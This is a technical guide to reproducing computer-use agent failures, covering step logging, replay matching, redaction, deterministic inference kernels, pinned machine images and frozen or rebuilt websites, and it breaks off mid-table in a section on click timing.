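For most teams, it seems best to log model calls, tool calls and screenshots on every run, and to add a browser or machine recorder only when those logs suggest a fault in an application. Because the heavier recorder is added after a failure, it can't capture that occurrence, so it is practical only for failures that happen fairly often.

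### What to log at each step

A useful log entry for one step contains:

- the run, step and attempt numbers, because client libraries sometimes retry a failed request without telling the harness
- the exact bytes of the request, except for login credentials
- the sampling settings that the developer chose and, as *Replayable Financial Agents* recommends, the settings actually sent
- the model version requested and the version named in the response
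- the raw response before any parsing, including errors and incomplete replies
- the screenshot as sent to the model, after any resizing or compression, and its hash
- the action as the model requested it and as the harness executed it, with the screen size and any error message
- the times of the screenshot, request, response and action
- the seeds and current states of any random-number generators the harness controls
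- a screenshot taken after the action

Zhao and colleagues' recorder takes screenshots before and after every action, and tries to take the second one even if the action fails. The timing of each image also matters. *Work2Skill* (2026), which describes recordings of people using computers, notes that an image from the moment of a click may not show the click's effect. It stores the gap in milliseconds between each action and its matching image.

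Here is an invented record for one step. Each hash, shortened here, is also the name of a file with the full contents.

```json
{
  "run": "expenses-07", "step": 14, "attempt": 1, "date": "2026-12-01",
  "model": {"requested": "example-model",
            "reported": "example-model-1120"},
  "sampling": {"chosen": {"temperature": 0, "seed": 7},
               "sent": {"temperature": 0}},
  "screenshot": {"file": "91b4...", "size": [1280, 720],
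                 "taken": "10:15:01.904"},
  "request": {"file": "5d1c...", "sent": "10:15:02.118"},
  "response": {"file": "e07a...", "received": "10:15:06.702"},
  "action": {"requested": {"click": [840, 412]},
             "executed": {"click": [1260, 618]},
             "screen": [1920, 1080],
             "started": "10:15:06.731", "error": null},
  "after": {"file": "c2f8...", "taken": "10:15:07.790"},
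  "generator_state": "77ab..."
}
```

The harness correctly scaled both coordinates by 1.5 (1920/1280), but the seed never reached the provider. The click came 4.8 seconds after the screenshot, including 4.6 seconds waiting for the model, so the developer should check whether the screen changed in the meantime.

Recording the starting seed is not enough to reproduce a run if the number of random draws can vary. Liu and Lu rebuilt one AppWorld run in two ways, with the same printed output, database contents and verdict. When they sent the same password-reset request to both, the printed responses matched, but the databases ended up with different rows because the random-number generators had reached different positions. Setting both generators to the same state before the request removed the difference.

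Login tokens caused a similar problem in the same run. One reconstruction had used a single token and the other had used 20, but the program printed only the first token. When Liu and Lu logged out the current token and then tried the first one, it worked in one reconstruction and failed in the other. A log of printed output would not have shown this difference, so the recorder should save full tool responses.

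The harness should write each entry to disk immediately, since a crash may be the failure under investigation. It should also store the log where the agent can't access it. Until a recent release of NovaFabric, a program could put a link in its own recording that made the secret scanner rewrite a file elsewhere on the computer.

### Stopping when a request does not match

During a replay, the harness may send a request that differs from the recorded one. If the recorder returns the saved response anyway, the harness will carry out an action that the model chose for a different request. For example, the model may have originally clicked "Save", but in the replay a dialog has a "Delete" button at that spot. Replaying the click would delete something, which the model never chose to do and which didn't happen in the original run.

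If a model or tool call during replay doesn't match the recording, the recorder should stop and report the difference, which often reveals an input that it failed to capture. Calling the live model instead would turn the replay into a new run without the developer knowing. Calling a live tool could be worse, since it might repeat a payment.

Existing tools differ in how strictly they check replayed calls against the recording. By default, NovaFabric stops with an error if a call has no saved response or if a saved response goes unused. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) requires both the position and the content of a request to match. Chawla and Koul's system checks how many times each kind of call occurs, so it can miss changes in their order.

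*reeltime* also stops when it finds no match, but by default it accepts a changed request from the same place in the code and reports the change as "drift". Its documentation suggests using this to edit a prompt and watch what happens next. This can test the surrounding code, but not whether the new prompt is better, because the saved response was generated from the old one. Docker's example of running 100 versions of an agent against one recording has the same limitation.

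Some differences between recorded and replayed requests are harmless. OpenAI's service generates random identifiers for tool calls, and Docker's recorder replaces them with standard values before comparing requests. Developers should keep a short, explicit list of such exceptions, because a field that looks like noise may matter. A token's expiry time is irrelevant to most tasks, for example, but an agent that reads it might decide to log in again.

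Screenshots need their own matching rule because a change in the on-screen clock gives a screenshot a new hash. Requests with fresh screenshots will therefore almost never match the recorded ones exactly. A replay can use the saved images or compare images within a stated tolerance.

### Secrets and personal data

Recordings of computer-use agents can contain nearly anything that appeared on the screen, including private messages, customer records and passwords. People tend to share these recordings by attaching them to bug reports or saving them alongside test code.

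Most recorders remove some secrets automatically, but this protects less than it may appear to. Docker's recorder strips the headers that carry login credentials but keeps the prompts and responses, which can include customer data or the contents of private files. Docker describes the resulting files as safe to commit to version control, which seems too optimistic.

Seyedkazemi Ardebili is more open about the gaps, reporting that NovaFabric's pattern-based scanner misses passwords, several kinds of access token and personal data in general. The recorder's "minimal" setting still saves the full content of model calls.

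Neither approach deals with screenshots. *reeltime* scrubs text but cannot scan binary data such as images. Blurring parts of a screenshot after the run protects the people in it, but the recording then no longer contains the image the model received.

Removing text can also break a replay. If the recorder replaces an account number with a placeholder, it has to make the same replacement in each new request before comparing that request with the recorded one. It must also use a different placeholder for each account, or the log won't show when the agent confused two accounts.

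Recordings of processes and virtual machines are even harder to clean, because changing the bytes a program read can change what it does on replay. They may also contain browser cookies and decrypted messages that never appeared on the screen.

The safest approach is to run the agent with test accounts and invented data, so the recordings contain little worth protecting. When a failure involves real users, the team can keep an encrypted original for a short, fixed period, limit who can open it, and share only a redacted copy. A developer can often read through the run using the redacted copy, but may need the original to replay it.

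## Making the model give the same output again

A recording can only return the model's reply to the original request. To find out whether the agent would have clicked the same button with one line of the prompt removed, a developer has to run the model again. The result is much easier to interpret if the model always gives the same output for the same input, because any difference must then come from the edited prompt.

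### Sampling, temperature and seeds

To produce each token, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could write next. The serving software turns these scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature. Suppose only two tokens are plausible, with logits 2 and 1. Their probabilities are 73% and 27% at temperature 1, and 88% and 12% at temperature 0.5. As T approaches 0, the first token's probability approaches 100%. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so the software takes the token with the highest logit instead, which is called greedy decoding.

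At higher temperatures, the software picks the token using a random number, which a seed can fix in advance. In this example, the simplest scheme picks the first token if the number is below 0.731 and the second if it is higher.

A seed can still fail to reproduce an output. If requests on a server share one random-number generator, the numbers each request gets depend on the other requests. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath et al., 2026) describes how SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, avoids this by computing each request's random noise from its own seed. The probabilities can also shift slightly between runs. If the random number is 0.7305 and the first token's probability falls from 0.731 to 0.730, the same seed picks a different token.

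Using one seed for every run would also defeat the purpose of repeating a task, which is to see how often the agent fails. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a study of clinical agents, points out that five runs with the same seed are one draw repeated. Giving each run a different seed avoids this problem, and if the seeds are saved, a developer can still repeat the model calls from any run on a server that honors seeds.

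Setting the temperature to 0 removes random sampling, but it can also change how well the agent works. One of the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and only 20.4% at temperature 0. A developer who debugs such an agent at temperature 0 may be studying failures that its users rarely see.

### Why temperature 0 does not suffice

Temperature 0 does not guarantee repeatable output, because computers don't do exact arithmetic. Many people assume it does, and *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, makes this assumption about the open-weight models it tests.

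Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Language models often use a 16-bit number format called BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1:

- (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
- (0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 gives 1, because 1.0016 rounds down to 1, and then 1.0027 does too.

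An error this small rarely matters unless two tokens are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Under different conditions, "know" fell to 46.64% and "have" rose to 46.65%. Greedy decoding therefore picked "have" instead of "know", and the model generated the rest of its output from a different text.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For one reasoning model, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. With a 32-bit format, the standard deviation fell to zero on those problems and to less than half a point on the other benchmarks they report. More precise arithmetic makes near-ties less likely to flip, but they still can.

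### How server load changes the output

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) argues convincingly that the scheduling of parallel GPU threads is not the main reason a server adds the same numbers in a different order. Thread scheduling is a common explanation, and the one Yuan and colleagues give. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same bits each time, even though the GPU was running many threads in parallel. Some GPU operations add numbers in whatever order they arrive, but language models seldom use them when generating text.

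Thinking Machines Lab traces the problem to the way servers group requests:

1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is.
2. The model has to compute a huge number of sums, many with thousands of terms. A large batch provides enough sums to keep every core of the GPU busy, so each core can compute whole sums by itself.
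3. With a small batch, some cores would be idle. The kernel, which is the program running on the GPU, may then split each sum among several cores and add up their subtotals.
4. The two groupings round differently, so the logits change slightly.
5. If two tokens were nearly tied, the model may now produce the other one.

The same request can therefore get a different answer because another user sent a request at the same time. If the batches were always the same, the outputs would be too. This fits the measurements in *Same Patient, Different Order*, where greedy decoding repeated exactly in 18 sets of 20 identical calls on the researchers' own setup. The researchers warn that this would not hold on a shared server.

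To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 distinct completions, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

It then switched to batch-invariant kernels, which always group a request's additions the same way. For example, when the model computes attention over 1,000 earlier tokens, an ordinary kernel might divide them into four blocks of 250 because four cores are free. The batch-invariant kernel always uses blocks of 256, with the remaining 232 in the last block, however many cores are free. With these kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical.

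### What repeatable output costs

Batch-invariant kernels were slow at first because they omit some GPU optimizations. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds on vLLM, another open-source serving program, and 55 seconds with the new kernels. Improving one of the kernels cut the time to 42 seconds.

vLLM and SGLang have since added their own deterministic modes. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's mode cut throughput by 24% to 36% on large sets of requests. It also slowed every request in a batch, even if only one needed repeatable output. In a test with 11 requests, one of which needed it, the server's total output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

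Their alternative, LLM-42 (January 2026), uses the ordinary kernels to generate text and then checks the result:

1. The server generates a few dozen tokens in the normal way, in whatever batch it likes.
2. It recomputes those tokens in a pass that always has the same size, so the additions always happen in the same order.
3. It keeps the tokens up to the first disagreement, takes the second pass's token at that point and discards the rest.
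4. It continues from there, using the intermediate results of the second pass.

LLM-42 works because checking many tokens at once is much faster than generating them one at a time, and disagreements are fairly rare. In the worst workload, the server regenerated 11% of tokens. In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second. Its overhead grows with the share of requests that need repeatable output, so it suits a server where most requests don't.

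Someone debugging an agent usually wants every call to be repeatable, and *DETENT* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) describes a much faster way to do that. Xin and colleagues observe that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant. The output changes because the server chooses a different kernel, or different settings for it, according to the batch. Detent finds the few values that determine this choice and fixes them in advance. Its latency per token was 1.04 to 1.17 times that of the standard settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for vLLM's and SGLang's own deterministic modes. When every request needed repeatable output, LLM-42's median latency was about four to five times Detent's. Xin and colleagues used their own port of LLM-42 for this comparison, but in a separate check its speed was within about 1% of the original's.

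Another system, *CoRun* (2026), pads batches to a fixed size so that the ordinary kernels always see the same shape.

Detent also makes random sampling repeatable. Xin and colleagues generated 512 seeded outputs at temperature 1 from each of three models, then generated them again alongside different requests, and all of them matched bit for bit. This is probably the most useful result here for debugging, because a developer can repeat an agent's output without changing its temperature.

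A team with its own server could often accept even doubled latency during an investigation. Live reruns are the exception, because slower replies delay the agent's clicks and can change the outcome.

### What a deterministic server does not cover

More than the batch size changes on a busy server. The server may process a long prompt in pieces, and it may reuse earlier work when a new request begins with the same text as an old one. Agents depend heavily on this reuse because each request repeats most of the one before. If the server has run out of memory and discarded the earlier work, it has to redo the computation, possibly with different rounding.

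*Vosti* (Qin, Du et al., 2026) tested whether the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang give identical logits under all these conditions, using two configurations of each. Three of the four configurations passed every comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, but all four had mismatches in every category with Gemma 3 4B. A "deterministic" setting therefore doesn't guarantee identical logits. The results don't show how often an agent would act differently, because different logits often lead to the same token.

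Qin and colleagues also built their own engine, Vosti, which passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They proved with verification software that batching and reuse cannot change its logits, assuming the compiler and GPU behave as specified. Vosti is slower than the standard modes of vLLM and SGLang. They also note that a deterministic engine can be consistently wrong, for example by returning zeros for every request.

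The model's output can also depend on the hardware and on how the server batches requests. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, Suzuki (2026) had Gemma 4 31B judge whether documents met regulatory requirements. With vLLM's batch-invariant mode on and eight clients sending requests at once, all 350 outputs matched the reference. With the mode off, the output varied on 58 of 70 prompts. The mode made the run only 18% longer. However, moving to a different GPU model changed the verdict in 30 of 650 assessments with identical prompts. Reducing the amount of prompt text that the server processed in one pass also changed some outputs when several requests ran together.

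*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes kernels that produce the same bits on different kinds of GPU. For now, it is safest to assume that an output will repeat only on the same GPU model with the same software and settings.

Quick checks can miss these problems. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) reports on tool-using agents run at temperature 0. In an initial check on one short task, the model gave identical output after the researchers reloaded it. In the full experiment, only 100 of 180 pairs of runs with identical prompts produced identical output.

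A better test would send requests from several points in a long recorded run, repeating each one many times while other traffic keeps the server busy. Five matching outputs are weak evidence, since they only rule out a chance of change above 45% per run. The test should also include real screenshots, because studies in this area mostly used text prompts, and processing images adds computation that may have its own problems.

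### Hosted and self-hosted models

A developer who uses a hosted model cannot control its kernels. Suzuki tested 14 hosted deployments, including versions of GPT-6, Claude 5.5 and Gemini 3.8, by sending each one the same 70 prompts five times on each of two days. No deployment gave identical output for every prompt, and 12 gave different verdicts across runs of at least one prompt. Eight rejected a temperature of 0. Google's four accepted the setting but ignore it, according to Google's documentation.

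A model's output can vary more through one provider than another. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted temperature 0, and over five runs in a day its output varied on 31 of the 70 prompts through Anthropic's service but on only two through Amazon's. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts all day, then changed one or two the next day. Consistent results from an afternoon's testing are therefore weak evidence that a hosted model will repeat an output next week.

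Seeds do not solve this either. Suzuki notes that providers describe them only as "best effort". In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) warn that exact replay may be unavailable with hosted models, and it was unavailable in the one case they tried.

With a hosted model, saved responses are the only dependable way to get the original output back. To test a changed prompt, the developer has to send both the old and new prompts many times and compare how often each leads to the bad action. This stops working when the provider retires the model, sometimes with only a few months' notice.

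With a self-hosted model, a developer can recompute any step of a run. Besides the requests, screenshots and sampling settings already in the log, this requires saving:

- the model's weights and the version of the serving software
- the type and number of GPUs, with their driver versions
- all the server's settings, including how it divides long prompts

The logged responses are still worth keeping. They will outlast the hardware, and without them nobody can tell whether a recomputed output is right.

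I doubt many teams will choose a model because it is easier to debug, and they have good reason not to switch models during an investigation, because a different model will have different failures.

### Repeatable failures and reliable agents

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested in April 2026 whether removing randomness also makes agents more reliable. They started from the large gap between GPT-5's pass@10 (about 78%) and its pass^10 (about 36%). They changed one source of variation at a time on OSWorld's 361 tasks and ran each task three times. Their main measure was the net change in the number of tasks solved in all three runs.

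They first replaced ordinary sampling at temperature 0.7 with temperature 0 and batch-invariant kernels. In another arm, they also had the model write a plan from the instruction and first screenshot, then gave it the same plan in every run. The table shows the share of tasks solved in all three runs, with the net change in brackets.

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Deterministic decoding | Deterministic decoding and fixed plan |
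|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.2% | 16.6% (−20) | 21.9% (−1) |
| OpenCUA | 12.5% | 18.0% (+20) | 18.8% (+23) |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 15.2% | 20.5% (+19) | 16.9% (+14) |

Deterministic decoding made Qwen less reliable and the other two models more reliable, and all three changes were statistically significant. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suggest that randomness helps an agent adapt to small changes on the screen. That may be part of the explanation, but the experiment can't separate the effect of determinism from that of a lower temperature. Qwen's average success rate also fell, from 32.9% to 29.3%, while the other two models' rates rose by more than three points, so the models may just be better or worse at temperature 0. Comparing temperature 0 with and without batch-invariant kernels would have been more informative.

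The fixed plan undid most of Qwen's loss but otherwise added little. (The net gain of 14 for UI-TARS doesn't fit the percentages, which imply about 6.) A plan written before the agent has opened any menus may well be wrong, and then every run begins with the same mistake. Plans based on earlier runs and the grader's verdicts on them worked better for some models. After two rounds, GPT-5 had gained 27 tasks and Kimi 2.5 had gained 15, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 had lost four.

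The cosmetic-change arm used these three stronger models with ordinary sampling. The researchers compared three runs on an unchanged desktop with a set of one unchanged run and two runs on desktops where they had changed the wallpaper, cursor size, dock position, icons or time zone. The net changes were −10 for GPT-5, −20 for Claude and −1 for Kimi.

Spelling out the grader's requirements in the instructions helped more. One original instruction was to make Times New Roman "the default Font". An agent could reasonably change the font for the current document or for all future documents, but the grader accepted only the second. GPT-5 rewrote the instructions, and people corrected 25 of the rewrites, most of which had made the task impossible. The net gains were 48 tasks for GPT-5, 22 for Claude and 9 for Kimi.

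Some of this gain comes from working around faulty graders. Another task required five addresses, but its grader accepted exactly three, so the instruction was rewritten to require three. That change raises the score without making the agent more dependable. Still, the font example shows a kind of failure that deterministic decoding can't fix. If an agent picks the wrong meaning 30% of the time, fixing the seed makes a particular run always fail or always succeed, but the agent will still misread the instruction in about 30% of runs with other seeds.

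A failure that repeats every time is ideal for debugging. Batch-invariant kernels remove differences in rounding, but the guarantee of the same output applies only to identical requests. A new screenshot that shows a different clock time is a different input, and the model may respond to it differently. In a live rerun, this can happen with the first screenshot.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) therefore recommends freezing or replaying the environment as well when testing whether a run repeats. If the harness supplies the original screenshots, a developer with a deterministic server can recompute the click at step 14 and test whether a different prompt changes it. Seeing what the new click would have done requires a working copy of the desktop or website, not just the saved screenshots.

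## Replacing live websites and desktops with repeatable ones

A good working copy of a website or desktop starts every run in the same state and responds the same way to the same actions. Live websites do neither, and while virtual machines do better, they need more upkeep than people expect, as OSWorld's history shows.

### How OSWorld drifted

The XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong released OSWorld in April 2024, after more than 400 hours of checking. Problems kept appearing after the release, and XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how a team of about ten people spent two months addressing more than 300 of them for a July 2025 revision.

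Many of the problems had been there from the start, such as ambiguous instructions and graders that rejected valid solutions. Others appeared because something outside the benchmark had changed:

- Speedtest removed the CSV export that one task required.
- Budget, a car-rental company, began showing CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out automated visitors).
- Chrome changed the addresses of some of its settings pages.
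- Reservation tasks became impossible as their dates passed.
- Google Drive, where the lab kept the benchmark's own files, temporarily blocked all downloads when too many people used them.

The lab rewrote graders, moved some tasks to other websites and flagged the tasks most likely to change again. This kept the benchmark usable, but live sites could still break it. Epoch AI, a research organization that reviewed the 361 tasks after the revision, found that about 10% relied on live web data. In one of these, the agent has to find a cheap hotel on TripAdvisor. The grader looks for elements at exact positions in the page's HTML, so every agent will fail if TripAdvisor rearranges the page.

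The tasks also changed. Epoch AI found that the benchmark's developers had edited about 10% of the instructions since July 2025. Someone who reruns an old failure may therefore be running a different task under the same name, so the log should include the benchmark's version.

*OSWorld 2.0*, released in June 2026, moves the 31 websites that hold task information, including email, banking and team chat, onto machines the tester controls. Before a run, the harness loads each site's starting data from a JSON file. The agent uses the site through a browser, and the grader reads the final data directly. The copies have invented names such as MailHub, partly to keep an agent that closes a tab from ending up in the real Gmail.

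Each release also has a manifest that lists the exact versions of the tasks, websites, harness code and machine images. The developers put corrections in a new release instead of editing an old one.

Some variation remains because the agent can still search and browse the open web, so a run may depend on a page that later changes. Ten of the 108 tasks also deliberately change while the agent is working, for example when a chat message raises a budget. Anyone reproducing a failure needs to know what triggers these changes. A message set to arrive after five minutes, rather than at a fixed point such as step 40, will reach a fast agent at a later step than a slow one.

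### Pinning the machine image

The simplest way to control a desktop is to start every run from the same saved virtual machine. This is not enough by itself, because the actual time, the network and the physical hardware all lie outside the saved copy. A team should therefore also fix:

- The clock. Set it to the same date and time after every reset, and turn off the service that corrects it over the network. Otherwise "next weekend" will mean different dates in different runs.
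- The time zone and language. Websites use them to choose date formats, currencies and sometimes content.
- Fonts. XLANG Lab installed a full set because missing fonts had changed the formatting of LibreOffice documents.
- Screen resolution and scaling. These determine where every button appears and how much of a page fits on the screen.
- Notifications, screen savers and first-run dialogs. Turn them all off, because they can cover a button or take keyboard focus, and some models are sensitive even to cosmetic changes.
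- Updates. Disable them for the operating system, the browser and its extensions.
- The network. Allow only the addresses that the task needs, and log every blocked request. If a task needs a live site, send its traffic through the same IP address each time, since some sites show different content in different countries.

A fixed clock can hide failures that depend on the date. If an agent mishandles bookings that run into the next month, it may fail only in the last few days of a month. To reproduce a particular failure, the developer should set the clock to the date and time of the original run. This works best with local websites, because a machine with the wrong date may reject a live site's security certificate.

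Hardware can also change the result of a run. When XLANG Lab moved OSWorld to Amazon's cloud, each new machine fetched parts of its disk only when a program needed them, so LibreOffice took a minute to open the first time. An agent that clicks during that minute may fail for a reason that disappears on the next attempt. The lab halved the disk image to 25 GB and adjusted the disk speed. It also tuned the delays between actions for different machine types, so a team should record which type it used.

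Setup commands can fail in the same way. The setup for one OSWorld task pressed the down key eight times to position the cursor, but sometimes the document had not opened yet, so the agent started from the wrong line. XLANG Lab fixed this by making the setup wait for files to open.

### Replaying archived pages

A machine image does not include the websites the browser visits. The easiest way to freeze them is to record the traffic between the browser and the sites' servers. Two common formats are HAR, which browsers' developer tools can export, and WARC, which web archives use.

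Replay works much as it does for model calls. The browser sends its requests to a replay server, which looks for a saved request with the same address and usually the same method (such as GET or POST), and returns the saved response. The browser runs the page's scripts again, so menus, sliders and date pickers work normally as long as they don't require data from the original server that wasn't saved.

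The main limitation is that the archive contains only what somebody recorded. If the agent opens a product page that nobody visited during the recording, the replay server has no response to return. The agent then sees an error that the real site would not have shown, so its behavior after that is not evidence about the original failure.

Matching can also fail for requests that are in the archive, because many URLs contain a timestamp, random number or session ID that changes between runs. Suppose the archive contains `/search?q=boots&t=1001` and the page now requests `/search?q=boots&t=2002`. The replay server has to ignore `t` to find the right response. If it also ignores `q`, an agent that searches for sandals will get results for boots, and the developer may blame the agent for choosing the wrong product.

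A web archive has no database to save changes. An agent may submit a comment and receive the recorded confirmation, but when it reloads the page, the comment will be missing. A careful agent might then post it again. Archives are therefore a poor choice for reproducing failures that involve saving data.

*WARC-Bench* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of these problems by using short tasks, such as choosing a date or filtering a list. A person can finish each of its 438 tasks in at most 20 actions. The pages come from 29 real websites and 62 that a language model generated. Each run gets its own copy of the archive, and most graders check the page itself, for example by reading the value of a slider.

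Most models did worse on the real sites than on the generated ones, which Srivastava and colleagues see as a reason to include real sites. That seems right, but the difficulty of the tasks clearly matters too. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 84% on generated sites and 82% on real ones in the development set, but only 65% on the test set, which consists of real sites. Freezing the pages did not make the agents repeatable, since GPT-5's test score still varied by about three points either way over three runs.

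Hantke, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Web Execution Bundles*, measured how closely replayed pages behave like the originals. They visited sites from a list of the 10,000 most popular and recorded each visit in HAR, in WARC and with a modified browser that logs what scripts do. They also counted how often scripts called two groups of browser functions. Then they loaded the HAR and WARC archives and counted again. For the 8,150 sites that worked in every format, the results were:

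| Compared with the original visit | Average difference in calls | Functions with the same count |
|---|---|---|
| Log from the modified browser | 0.7% | 93% |
| HAR replay | 13.9% | 54% |
| WARC replay | 13.3% | 54% |

The 0.7% figure is for the modified browser's log of a visit, not a replay, and it shows that the log was nearly complete. The log helps a developer find out what a page did, but an agent can't click on it to try something else. That requires a replay, where the difference was about 13%.

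The effect of this difference on agents is hard to estimate. Most of the mismatches were calls missing from the replay, and Hantke and colleagues trace some of them to advertisements and bot checks that need a live server. Few tasks depend on either. But their measurements cover page loads, and an agent that clicks through a site for 50 steps has many more chances to reach something that doesn't replay.

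The browser version also affects the result. Since 2015, Chromium has blocked insecure scripts on secure pages, so a page archived before then may behave differently in a modern browser. It makes sense to store the browser with the archive.

### Running the application locally

Running the whole application, including its database, avoids the problem of unrecorded requests. WebArena does this with open-source software, including an online shop, a forum and the code-hosting system GitLab. The agent can open any page, and any comment it posts stays on the site.

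Because changes persist, someone has to undo them before the next run. If one run adds an item to a cart, the next may start with that item already there. The evaluations in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) therefore begin with a reset of the websites and a fresh login. To reproduce a failure, a developer needs the database as it was when the failed run began. Even then, labels such as "posted 3 hours ago" depend on the clock, and background jobs may finish in a different order.

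Local applications can also depend on someone else's server. *Web$hell* (2026) reports results for only 789 of WebArena's 812 tasks because the Wikipedia data for the other 23 was no longer available to download. Srivastava and colleagues left out WebArena's map tasks because they had trouble with an online map service. A simple precaution is to keep copies of all the images and data, then run every task once with the internet disconnected.

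Tasks on a repeatable website can still be graded incorrectly. *WebArena Verified*, a 2025 audit of all 812 tasks, kept the original applications but clarified ambiguous instructions and repaired faulty graders. The old graders often just checked whether an answer contained certain text. The new ones compare values according to their type and, for tasks that change something, check the application's stored state. With the one agent tested, these changes reduced false negatives (correct work marked as failed) by about 11%. The audit also produced a subset of 137 difficult tasks that costs 83% less to run.

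Later users of the revised benchmark describe a grader that examines the browser's network traffic. *Environment Maps* (2026) found that this grader caught mistakes that task-specific graders had passed, including answers the agent had made up. But *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) points out that it accepts only a particular browser request. The agent in that study could create the forum post a task asked for without sending that request, so the grader would have missed a correct result. Checking the stored data is safer for an agent that may use a site's programming interface as well as its pages.

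### Building websites with fixed responses

Developers get the most control by writing the website themselves. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* describes WebStep, a 2026 benchmark with ten such sites and 1,800 tasks, in which the same state and action always lead to the same next state:

sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ is the agent's action and T is a fixed function. The state includes the current page, search terms, filters, open dialogs and the details the agent has seen so far. When the agent applies a filter, the page passes the action to the underlying model of the site, which computes the new state. The site then redraws the page from that state.

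The starting state and the list of actions therefore determine the whole sequence of states. A developer can share a failure by sending both, along with the site's version, instead of a copy of the machine. A successful run and a failed one from the same starting state are also easy to compare, because their states are identical until their actions differ.

The guarantee applies to meaningful actions such as "open this item", not to raw clicks. The agents needed 1.5 to 2.7 clicks or keystrokes per meaningful action, depending on the model. If a button moves slightly and a click misses it, the site receives a different action or none. Two runs in the same state could also have slightly different screenshots, which might change the model's next action.

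Most sites need some randomness, for example to generate products or order numbers. They can still be repeatable if all the random values come from one seed. The site must also save the generator's position, as Liu and Lu's AppWorld runs showed. The same seed can determine simulated faults, such as a dropped connection. For the time, the site should read a simulated clock that the harness controls instead of the computer's clock.

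Building these sites used to take a lot of work, but coding agents have made it much easier. A coding agent wrote WebStep's sites from recordings of live ones, and people reviewed the results. *WebAnything* (Xie, Cai et al., 2026) automated the whole process and rebuilt 244 real websites as local copies that a harness can reset. The recorded model calls cost an average of $2.63 per site, although this leaves out some calls and other expenses.

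A copy can look right and still work badly. Xie and colleagues compared five of their automatically built sites with versions that people had built with the help of a coding agent. The automatic copies looked more like the originals, with a pixel similarity of 0.92 against 0.81, but they passed all their functional tests in only 63% of cases, compared with 77% for the human-assisted copies. The agent that builds a copy can't see the original site's server, so it has to infer how the server behaves. Its own checks can also miss errors. They passed in 219 of 229 reports, but a separate checking agent found real discrepancies in 39. Before using a rebuilt site to investigate a failure, a developer should test the function involved against the original.

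### Live sites and frozen sites

The case for testing on live websites is that people use agents there. Live sites have advertisements, redesigns and bot checks, and an agent that can't handle them is of little use. Frozen benchmarks also tend to leave out the hardest sites. Srivastava and colleagues chose sites they could archive, which often rules out sites that block bots.

Frozen sites are useful because nobody can undo a change to a live one. If an agent fails on Monday and passes on Tuesday after a developer edits its prompt, a change to the site may be the reason. Tests on live sites also become outdated quickly. *Web$hell* used only 420 of the 680 questions in WebWalkerQA, a 2025 benchmark, after dropping those whose source pages had disappeared or no longer contained the answer. Repeated runs on a live site can do harm too, since checking a fix with 29 runs of a hotel-booking task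 could make 29 real bookings.

As a compromise, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built three websites for *TimeWarp*, each with six interfaces that imitate designs from different periods of the web. They kept the data and the 231 goals the same in every version. Agents that relied on screenshots were more vulnerable to changes in design than agents that read the page's text. This setup tests redesigns under controlled conditions, but only for three sites and for designs the researchers thought to include.

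Frozen sites seem clearly better for debugging if the failure also happens on them, so that is the first thing to check. If a failure that is common on the live site never appears in 20 runs on the copy, the cause is almost certainly something the copy left out, such as advertisements, bot checks or a slow server. Once a fix works on the copy, a few runs on the live site can show whether anything else makes the agent fail there.

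The right environment depends on the failure:

| Type of failure | Environment to try first | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong edit in a desktop application | Pinned machine image with the network off | Effects of updates and different hardware |
| Wrong date, filter or menu choice on a real page | Archived page | Pages nobody recorded and anything the server saves |
| Mistake in an order, post or other saved record | Local application with a restored database | Features specific to a commercial site |
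| Wrong turn somewhere in a long search | Purpose-built site with fixed responses | The clutter of real pages |
| Failure to notice new information during a task | Purpose-built site with scripted messages | Interruptions nobody planned |
| Failure after a redesign | Frozen copies of the old and new versions | Later redesigns |
| CAPTCHA, regional block or advertisement | Live site, with full recording and a test account | A guarantee that the failure will happen again |

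## Controlling the timing of clicks, page loads and screenshots

Even on a pinned machine with a local website, page load times and model response times vary slightly between runs. Two runs from the same snapshot can diverge because a button moved just before the click in one run and just after it in the other.

### The race between screenshot and click

Here is an invented example, in which an agent is about to press the Continue button on a form:

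| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
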